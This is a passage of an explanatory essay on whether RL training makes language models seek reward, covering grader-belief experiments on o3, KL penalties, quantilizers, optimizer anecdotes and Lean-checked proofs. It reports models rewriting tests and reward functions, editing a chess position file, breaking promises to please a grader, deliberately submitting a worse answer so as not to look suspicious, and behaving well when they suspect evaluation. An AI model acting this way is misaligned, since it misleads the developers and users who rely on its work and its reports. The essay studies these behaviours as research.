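In 2022, Turner doubted that thoughts about reward would occur early enough in training to be reinforced. He argued that a robot is no more likely to start out thinking "I'll pick this up because it leads to reward" than "I'll pick this up because it leads to the wall being blue". Turner has since withdrawn this argument for language models, which have read about reinforcement learning before being trained with it. They may also have read that clever AIs try to get reward, and may act as those AIs do. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely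 than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

Once a model sometimes reasons about reward, the habit can spread if it pays. *Physics of RL*, the toy model in which such reasoning came to dominate on diverse tasks, divides a model's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. If p is the share of attempts with such reasoning, then

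expected reward = p × s_reward + (1 − p) × s_local

Here s_reward is the average reward when the model reasons about reward, and s_local is the average when it relies on task-specific skills it has learned. Training makes reasoning about reward more common as long as s_reward is higher than s_local. But when p, the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, is small, the model practices its task-specific skills in nearly every attempt. If s_local catches up with s_reward before reasoning about reward becomes common, that reasoning stays rare.

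Training on varied tasks can make the habit of working out what earns reward much more common. As in the earlier arithmetic, suppose the habit starts with odds of one in a million, and each round of training multiplies those odds by 1.1 while the habit has an advantage. Suppose also that local skills catch up after 50 rounds on any one task. If the developer spends 200 rounds on a single task, the habit gains only in the first 50 and ends up in about 0.01% of attempts. If the developer splits the 200 rounds equally among four tasks, the model has to learn new local skills for each, but the habit carries over. It then gains in all 200 rounds and ends up in 99.5% of attempts.

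This example is simpler than the equations in *Physics of RL*, where the number of environments needed grows roughly as a power of how rare the habit was at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops this kind of reasoning into a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they checked the framework against actual reinforcement learning runs. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

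If that is right, the standard remedy of varied training has a drawback. It removes narrow shortcuts because they stop working, as the video game agent's did once the coin moved. But a model that predicts what the grader will reward, and acts on it, does well in every environment, so adding environments doesn't expose it.

Readers of *Physics of RL* raised two good objections. First, reasoning about reward may depend on skill at the particular task, since knowing that the tests determine the reward doesn't help a model fix a bug it doesn't understand. Second, many other things carry over between tasks, including arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking. The habit of working out what the user wants should also carry over, and if the rewards are accurate, it will earn as much reward as reasoning about reward does. Reasoning about reward has an advantage only where the reward departs from what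 the user wants, or where thinking about the grader makes good answers easier to find.

Some evidence suggests that representing the grader helps real models earn reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and that the difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Suppressing part of a network can do other damage, but a drop in reward is what we would expect if the representation had been helping the model earn it.

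Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training favors because they lead to high scores. The paper considers it far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers can change which motivations score well. For example, inoculation prompting gives a model permission to cheat during training, so a model that simply follows instructions can score nearly as high as one that seeks reward.

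### Teaching o3 what its grader likes

A model that does what its grader rewards is hard to tell apart from one that does what its users want, because a good grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues distinguished these behaviors in OpenAI's o3 by changing what the model believed about its grader.

Their first attempt failed in an instructive way. They trained models on invented documents about what a single authority preferred, such as the grader, the users or European law. A model that the researchers had built to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore gave two authorities opposite preferences. In one set of documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and in the other set it's the reverse.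 If R is how often the model uses double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers double, users single) − R(grader prefers single, users double)

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero. A positive gap means the model follows its grader over its users, and a negative gap means the reverse. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that changes near 0% or 100% would still be visible. To check the method, they trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please.

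They then applied it to versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents instead put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little during the run, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

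Quotation marks harm nobody, but the same pattern appeared in the test where the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version had broken its promise at about the same 87% rate before it saw any documents. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it read in the same documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

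This is the best evidence against the simplest form of Turner's objection. The trash-collecting robot's behavior doesn't depend on what makes someone press the button, but the late version of o3 behaved differently depending on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the invented documents may favor one authority in a way nobody noticed, that the models did not always recall what the documents had taught them, and that the results may not extend beyond the kinds of tasks tested.

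The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and the failure to find an effect could have several causes, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically makes a model follow its grader. The kind of behavior rewarded in training also seems to matter. Højmark and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b shifted towards its grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

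### Does a model that cheats value reward?

After reports that language models often hack their rewards, people asked Turner whether this refuted the 2022 argument. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behavior. In specification gaming, an AI finds a solution its developers did not intend, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. In reward optimization, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner says that nearly all recorded cases are specification gaming.

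Turner's test is whether a system reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. Anthropic once tried to lead Claude gradually into rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner doesn't think a model's own statements are enough to establish whether it seeks reward. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

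The o3 experiment doesn't pass Turner's test either. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, even if it wants the grader's approval only to avoid being retrained. A model that had learned a rule like "work out what the grader likes, then do that" would count, and it could follow that rule without comparing outcomes. Some of the transcripts come close to passing the test, though. In one, the user asks for an odd number, data attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones, and a late version of o3 deliberately answers with an even number. The researchers chose that transcript as a striking example, so it doesn't show how common such answers are.

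Another case looks more like a comparison of outcomes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of maximizing the score would have led it to submit the correct answers, so in this case at least, the model seems to have considered what would happen after each choice.

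The distinction between gaming a specification and valuing reward matters less for the optimization argument than for Turner's. A program with hard-coded test answers is useless to the customer, whatever the assistant was trying to achieve. The low rate of tampering is not very reassuring either. Eight in 33,000 is about one in 4,000, which is more common than the one-in-10,000 failure that 10,000 draws were likely to select. Tampering might not stay rare if a training environment rewarded it more than honest work.

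The motive affects how an assistant behaves in new situations. If the test files are on a server that the assistant can't edit, an assistant with only a habit of editing them will fail, while one that works out what the grader checks will look for another way to satisfy it. If there is no grader, as with much work after release, the first assistant will behave as before, but Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing then ties the second one's behavior to what its developers want.

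A developer can't find out which kind of assistant it has by asking it, or by stating the grader's preference in a prompt. In some of the transcripts, models recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned in 41–51% of samples that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and only three days of testing.

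### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Outcome-maximizers with a wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for such consistency by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and the variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. The paper defines *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

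incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a programming job will take 60 minutes, and two assistants estimate the time. One always answers 70. Its squared error is 100, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. The other answers 50 half the time and 70 the other half. Its average squared error is also 100, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1.

In the models and tasks that Hägele and colleagues studied, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less. The researchers infer that failures of future AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

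This supports the view that current models are not consistent maximizers. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If an old model has a squared bias of 90 and a variance of 10, its incoherence is 10%. If a new model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, its incoherence is 80%, although its total error is 5 rather than 100 and its answers vary less.

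Variation between attempts also doesn't show that a model lacks a goal during any one of them. An assistant might edit the tests in one attempt, reconfigure the server in another and delete the failing code in a third, causing different damage each time but always trying to get the tests to pass.

Variation in a model's answers can also make selection more dangerous. If a model gave the same answer every time, the best of 10,000 answers would be the same as the first. Best-of-n sampling can pick out a rare failure only because the answers differ. So although an incoherent model is unlikely to work consistently towards a single terrible outcome, it can still produce terrible answers that get selected because they score highly.

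### Which failures need an outcome-maximizer?

The table sets out what has to do the ranking in some of the failures discussed so far.

| Failure | What ranks the options | Does the model have to compare outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant habitually edits tests | The training process | No |
| The best-scoring of 10,000 answers is a bad one | Software outside the model | No |
| The assistant finds a new trick on a server it never met in training | The model, during one task | Yes, but only for that task |
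| An agent builds extra machines to make a full cauldron slightly more certain | The model, whenever it could gain anything by acting | Yes, and it must care about tiny gains |

Turner's and Grace's objections are strongest against the last row, where the predicted behavior depends on a system that keeps maximizing after any reasonable agent would have stopped. None of the experiments shows a trained model doing that. The objections are weakest against the first two rows, which describe things that already happen. The evidence for the third row is mixed but growing. Redwood Research describes the misbehavior of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the pursuit of high scores.

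The two labels in the objection may also be too coarse. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing language models by their "cognitive patterns", which are internal computations that particular contexts can trigger and that influence the model's actions. Picking up trash on sight is such a pattern, and working out what the grader will reward could be another. One model can contain both, along with a pattern that compares outcomes when a task is hard enough to need it. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model does to some degree on some kinds of task.

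Turner concluded from the 2022 argument that developers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximize, since no trained system will maximize it, and should instead ask how training can produce good motives. The second half of this advice is sound. But training ranks a model's attempts by their reward whether or not the model pursues reward, so developers who want good motives still need to avoid rewarding bad ones more.

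## Do pretraining and KL penalties hold back unusual behavior?

Training can only reward what a model produces, and a language model starts out producing roughly what people would write. Given a failing test, a base model usually does what a programmer might: repair the code, make an ordinary mistake or give up. Bizarre solutions are therefore rare at first. Many developers also add a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving far from its original behavior. If these restraints are strong enough, the extreme solutions that Yudkowsky describes may stay too rare to matter, even if they would score highest.

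### Faces without noses

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If a system's goals leave out one component, such as the dislike of boredom, the future it ranks highest might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. Yet networks trained on photographs of faces learn to include the nose. Almost all the portraits on a website of generated faces look normal, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. People who write down human values from memory can leave out the dislike of boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory can leave out the nose. A network that learns values from many examples should make smaller errors, and Grace can't think of a small error in values that would be a disaster.

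Critics answered that the portraits don't show what a maximizer would produce, because the website draws faces at random from a learned distribution and so shows typical ones. A maximizer would search for the image that a face detector scores as most face-like, and such searches have produced nightmarish pictures. Under strong optimization, the detector has to be accurate even on images unlike any in its training data, while a generator only has to be accurate on ordinary faces.

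The two sides are describing different systems. A company that takes one answer from a base model is like the website, while a company that keeps the best of 100,000 answers is closer to the maximizer. Most AI products fall in between. They draw from a learned distribution that training has shifted towards higher-scoring answers, so their behavior depends on the size of that shift.

### How much can a rare answer gain?

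Under a KL penalty, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the policy maximizes

Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β Σₓ π(x) ln [π(x) / π₀(x)]

Here r(x) is the reward for output x, and β is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we include that condition with a multiplier η and set the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero:

r(x) − β (ln [π(x) / π₀(x)] + 1) + η = 0

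Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each base probability by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales. An output that the base model would never produce stays at zero.

Training multiplies the odds of one output against another by the exponential of their difference in reward divided by β. Suppose a hack that makes up one in 10,000 answers before training gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. With β = 0.5, the odds of the hack rise by a factor of 7, and it remains very rare. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of 22,000, and the hack makes up 69% of answers.

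Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers. The good answer is acceptable with probability 0.9, the mediocre one with probability 0.6 and the bad one with probability 0.4. The base model gives the first two 49% each and the bad one 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the bad answer has in abundance, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Applying the formula with different penalties gives these results:

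| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2.2% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 3.8% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 2.8% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | about 0 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | about 0 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | about 0 | 99.9% | 0.40 |

A moderate penalty is better than a very strong or very weak one. As β falls, training first moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, and only later to the bad one, whose lead over the good answer is just 0.02. When β is below about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the base model. The penalty can work well, but a developer needs some measure of true quality to set it.

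Many tasks have only two rewards, pass and fail. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that the formula then leaves the ratio between any two correct answers unchanged. The ratio between an honest solution and a hack that both pass therefore also stays the same, whatever the value of β. If the base model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, hacks make up 1% of the passing answers before and after training. If it solves a harder problem honestly only 0.01% of the time and still hacks it 0.1% of the time, hacks make up 91%.

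Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Models come to concentrate on a few kinds of correct answer, so a hack's share may end up larger or smaller than it was at the start.

### Choosing at random from the best

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves on average, so one output can still become much more common. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, designed the *quantilizer*, which limits every output separately. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would do, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

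No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. If D(a) is the chance of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its chance under the quantilizer, and c(a) a cost that is never negative, then

Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ D(a) c(a)

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much, however badly the designers chose the score. The table applies these limits to a one-in-10,000 failure that scores higher than everything else.

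| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| One draw from the trusted distribution | 0 | 0.01% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 4.6 | 1% |
| Worst policy that a limit of 4.6 nats allows | 4.6 | 57% |

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it can only choose among answers the model has sampled. Keeping the best of ten answers makes each failure at most ten times as likely as it would be in a single sample. The post *explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer in much this way, by sampling from a base model that has had no reinforcement learning.

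Choosing at random from the top 1% gives worse results on average than choosing the best option. If scores follow a bell curve, a random choice from the top 1% averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. The limit also applies to brilliant solutions. If the trusted distribution produces an ingenious repair one time in a million, picking from the top 1% produces it at most one time in 10,000.

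The guarantee covers a single decision. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps, and a person would take each step 10% of the time, so the whole sequence has a chance of one in ten billion. If each of these steps scores highest among the available options, a quantilizer that chooses each one separately from the top 10% will take all ten. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of trusted distribution. If ordinary actions already carry a small risk of enormous harm, 100 times their expected harm may be unacceptable.

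Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a jumping robot earned points for leaning forward, so an agent that maximized points fell over. The maximizing agents gamed the score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. But the quantilizers seldom beat plain imitation. Picking from the top 1% clearly beat it in the robot game, while in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theory predicted that quantilizers would do best in a pinball game, the only one of the three where the guarantee applied, but they did not.

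### What an imitator can't rule out

Both restraints compare the system with an imitator, a model of human behavior that may be wrong. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why such errors matter in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose people never delete a customer's files, but the imitator gives deletion a 1% chance because it hasn't seen enough examples to rule it out. A policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, even though the policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite.

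Their main theorem shows that after an event the imitator has never seen, some policy earns close to the highest possible expected reward while staying within a certain KL divergence of the imitator. That bound depends on the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the reward, the event and the level of reward to aim for, not on how safely the people being imitated behaved.

The proof pairs every hypothesis about the people being imitated with a twin that is identical until the event, after which the people do whatever earns the most reward. For example, the hypothesis that they are careful programmers is paired with the hypothesis that they are careful programmers only until the event. Both fit all the data so far equally well. If the twin takes Δ more bits to write as a program, an ideal imitator that prefers short programs must give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the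 original. The imitator therefore always leaves some probability for pursuing reward after the event, and an optimizer can switch to that behavior with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

The switch adds to the KL divergence only once. If Δ is 1,000, it adds at most 693 nats, which is less than 0.001 nats per word for a system that writes a million words. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word. More data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the events that are still unprecedented take a longer program to describe. They prove that the length of this program grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

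### The silent teacher

Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, to write the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The researchers built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed a set limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

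With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Because empty lines are short, many fit into a conversation of fixed length. The agent used most of its allowance on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction but couldn't always keep the conversation empty.

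In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo picked the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations, the 20-nat agent was silent for an even larger share of its turns, although its divergence per word was lower.

A KL divergence of ten nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, Mixtral gave this simple pattern a higher probability than human behavior justified, and the agent exploited that.

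The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer amplifying a simple behavior that people rarely show, but the theory also requires that the highest-reward policies are generally simple, which the experiment doesn't show. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every possible program, which no computer can run, and an agent able to find the best policy. It proves that a dangerous policy can lie within the limit, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. Calling such a policy dangerous also requires assuming that nearly maximal reward is bad for people, as it might be if the surest way to get it were to seize control of the reward.

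Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses allows. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of human behavior is among the hypotheses, any policy is at least as close to the people being imitated as it is to the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

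### Do developers still use the penalty?

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models were trained with KL regularization. That practice has since weakened with reasoning models, which developers train on problems whose answers a program can check. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. To avoid reward hacking, it also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but a coding assistant may be able to change the tests that check its work.

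Dropping the penalty often improves results. *APO* (2025) reports that a model trained without it did better on reasoning tasks at most stages of training, but worse on general tests. *CARE-RFT* (2026) explains that the penalty on a word grows without limit as the starting model's probability for that word approaches zero, so the model can't explore unfamiliar reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that different subjects need penalties of different strengths and that mathematics can do best with a weak penalty or none.

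Other developers keep the penalty but make it very small. *Euston* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 and notes that this leaves the model free to move far from its starting point. With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula would multiply the odds of a passing answer by up to e^1000, a number with 435 digits. Training algorithms rescale the reward and spread the penalty over the text, so that exact figure doesn't apply to actual training, but a penalty this small can hardly stop a hack that earns full reward.

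Two experiments with this coefficient support this. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, where models could rewrite their own tests, Phi-4-mini-instruct ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 78.9%. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang et al., 2026) trained a small Qwen model on math problems with a loophole. The model's measured reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, while its true reward peaked at about 0.5 and had fallen to zero after two passes through the data.

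They then tried restricting the direction of training instead of the distance. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved, and then allowed reinforcement learning to move the parameters only in those directions. The true reward stayed above 0.5 for the same two passes. The method requires clean examples, and the result is preliminary and comes from one small model, but it suggests that a restraint can work without keeping the model close to where it started.

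### How far do models move, and where do hacks come from?

The training curves in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, show the KL divergence growing gradually throughout reinforcement learning. A large divergence doesn't necessarily mean new behavior, since a model can diverge a lot by making an existing behavior more common. *AGPO* (2026) reviews studies in which reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable at solutions the base model could already find. When given many attempts at each problem, the trained models solved fewer problems than their base models. If this holds for longer training, pretraining largely determines which solutions a model can reach, and reinforcement learning makes some of them more likely.

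That protects against a hack only if the starting model seldom tries it. The two models in *From Rebound to Remedy* date from late 2024, before most developers trained models by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Even so, from the first step of training, they tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of their attempts. Most of these early rewrites failed because the models wrote real tests that their own code could not pass. Programmers routinely rewrite tests, which may be why the models tried it so often.

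Pretraining text could also make deliberate cheating more likely, since it includes stories and research papers about AIs that cheat. The early test-rewriting is weak evidence for this, because both models were trained to follow instructions after pretraining, and either stage could have produced the habit. Researchers could separate the two by pretraining matching models with and without text about cheating, then giving them the same later training.

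### How strong is the brake?

Pretraining does hold back plans that need many unusual steps. If each of ten steps has a 1% chance, the base model produces the whole plan one time in 10^20, and no developer will draw that many samples. This restraint weakens if training rewards each step, because each one can then become common before the next is needed. Pretraining does little to prevent ordinary cheating, which takes one or two steps and often resembles normal programming.

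A KL penalty could prevent such cheating if developers made it strong enough. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of using a hack at the start of training, and the hack is the only way to pass some task. With rewards of 0 and 1, the penalty coefficient β has to be about 0.22 to keep that chance below 1%. On another task, the same penalty would let a 1% chance of an honest solution rise only to about 50%. Developers who want reliable solutions to hard problems therefore have a strong reason to choose a weaker penalty, and many do, according to published recipes. Stopping training early has a similar drawback, and Gao and colleagues found that it had about the same effect as the penalty.

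The penalty also keeps a model close to its starting point, whether or not that point is safe. Developers often start from a model trained to imitate other models' answers. In *Countdown-Code*, a few of those answers were hacks, and a penalty that kept the model close to them would have preserved the hacking.

Neither pretraining nor a KL penalty limits what happens after release. A customer's software can still pick a rare failure out of many answers, even if the model has stayed very close to human writing.

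## Why have many powerful optimizers worked without disaster?

Some of the strongest optimizers ever built had no KL penalty and no human examples to start from. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, then beat Stockfish, the leading chess engine of the time. It surprised grandmasters by sacrificing pieces for advantages that appeared many moves later. The optimization argument predicts unusual solutions like these, but people welcomed them, and some grandmasters copied AlphaZero's ideas.

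### Exact goals and confined moves

The rules of chess define winning completely, so any checkmate is a real win. An engine can't search every line to the end, so during a game it uses an estimate of who is ahead as a proxy for winning. But AlphaZero learned its estimates from the results of finished games, so training corrected errors that made it lose. A chess engine also can only move pieces, so it can't carry out a plan that causes damage outside the game.

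Limiting a chess program to chess moves matters as much as giving it an exact goal. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer and asked them to beat Stockfish, and some of them edited the file that stored the position. The goal was still to win at chess, but the models could do more than make chess moves.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of building blocks. Training favored predictions close to shapes that biologists had measured, which is nearly what its users want. AlphaFold also outputs only a predicted shape and an estimate of its confidence. It takes no action, and biologists can test the prediction before they rely on it.

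Protein designers used AlphaFold as a proxy, searching for new sequences that it confidently predicted would fold into a chosen shape. Many of the proteins did not dissolve when made in a laboratory, because the search had selected for AlphaFold's errors. The laboratory tests exposed the problem, and the designers changed their method.

### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

Linear programming finds the best plan when the score and all the limits are weighted sums. The textbook chapter *Linear Programming* lists uses in transportation, production planning, finance and personnel scheduling. One of the oldest examples is the search for the cheapest adequate diet. If x_j is the amount of food j, c_j its price, a_ij the amount of nutrient i in each unit of it, and b_i the amount of that nutrient a person needs, the problem is to

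minimize Σⱼ c_j x_j, subject to Σⱼ a_ij x_j ≥ b_i for every nutrient i, and x_j ≥ 0

George Dantzig invented the standard method for solving such problems. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls its first large test, in 1947, on a problem with 77 foods and nine requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to find a diet that cost $39.69 a year. The economist George Stigler had already found one costing $39.93 with a clever rule of thumb.

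This problem always has an extreme solution. With nine requirements, at least one cheapest diet contains no more than nine of the 77 foods and leaves out the other 68 or more. Such omissions are usually harmless in a transport plan, because nobody minds if a route carries no trucks. But people care about many features of a diet besides its price and nutrients.

In the early 1950s, Dantzig needed to lose weight and let a computer choose his meals from more than 500 foods. The menu had to stay under 1,500 calories a day and make him feel as full as possible, which he measured by the weight of the food minus the water in it. The first menu was a bit strange but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water.

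After Dantzig removed vinegar, the program's next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three. The next menu included two pounds of bran and, after he capped that, two pounds of molasses. His wife, Anne, then wrote her own diet using some good ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds on it.

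This anecdote was told decades later, but it closely matches Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy. The doctor's answer also suggests how an objective ends up omitting something important. Nobody had written down a limit on salt because people kept to one without being told.

The optimizer did no harm because Dantzig read each menu before eating it, and the faults were obvious. Reading the menu would not have revealed every fault. The nine nutritional requirements of 1947 could not include vitamin B12, which chemists first isolated in 1948. A minimum-cost diet might have left it out without looking odd, and a deficiency can take years to appear.

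### Seventeen million lines of proof

The mathematical AI systems of 2026 search at least as hard as a chess engine, and much of their output goes through Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step. If the kernel works correctly, it rejects every invalid proof, no matter how many the search proposes.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, produced with AI, is 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. People only needed to check the theorem's statement, because software could check the proof. Experts had already vetted that statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so the search could not substitute an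 easier one. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof and that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

When the statement is new, the search may prove something other than what people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

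This mistake is fairly safe, since a working kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that an AI agent had approved in several rounds of self-review. The agent kept failing to prove them and kept proposing bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof succeeds. In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of experts a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests,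 and the proof passed them. By Xena's count, OpenAI has published 290 papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code might assume so.

Translating a written proof into Lean creates a similar gap. The usual measure of success is whether Lean accepts the result, and an AI can meet it by changing the meaning. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. The computer check supports the formal theorem, but the written argument needs to be checked separately.

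### When the checker is wrong

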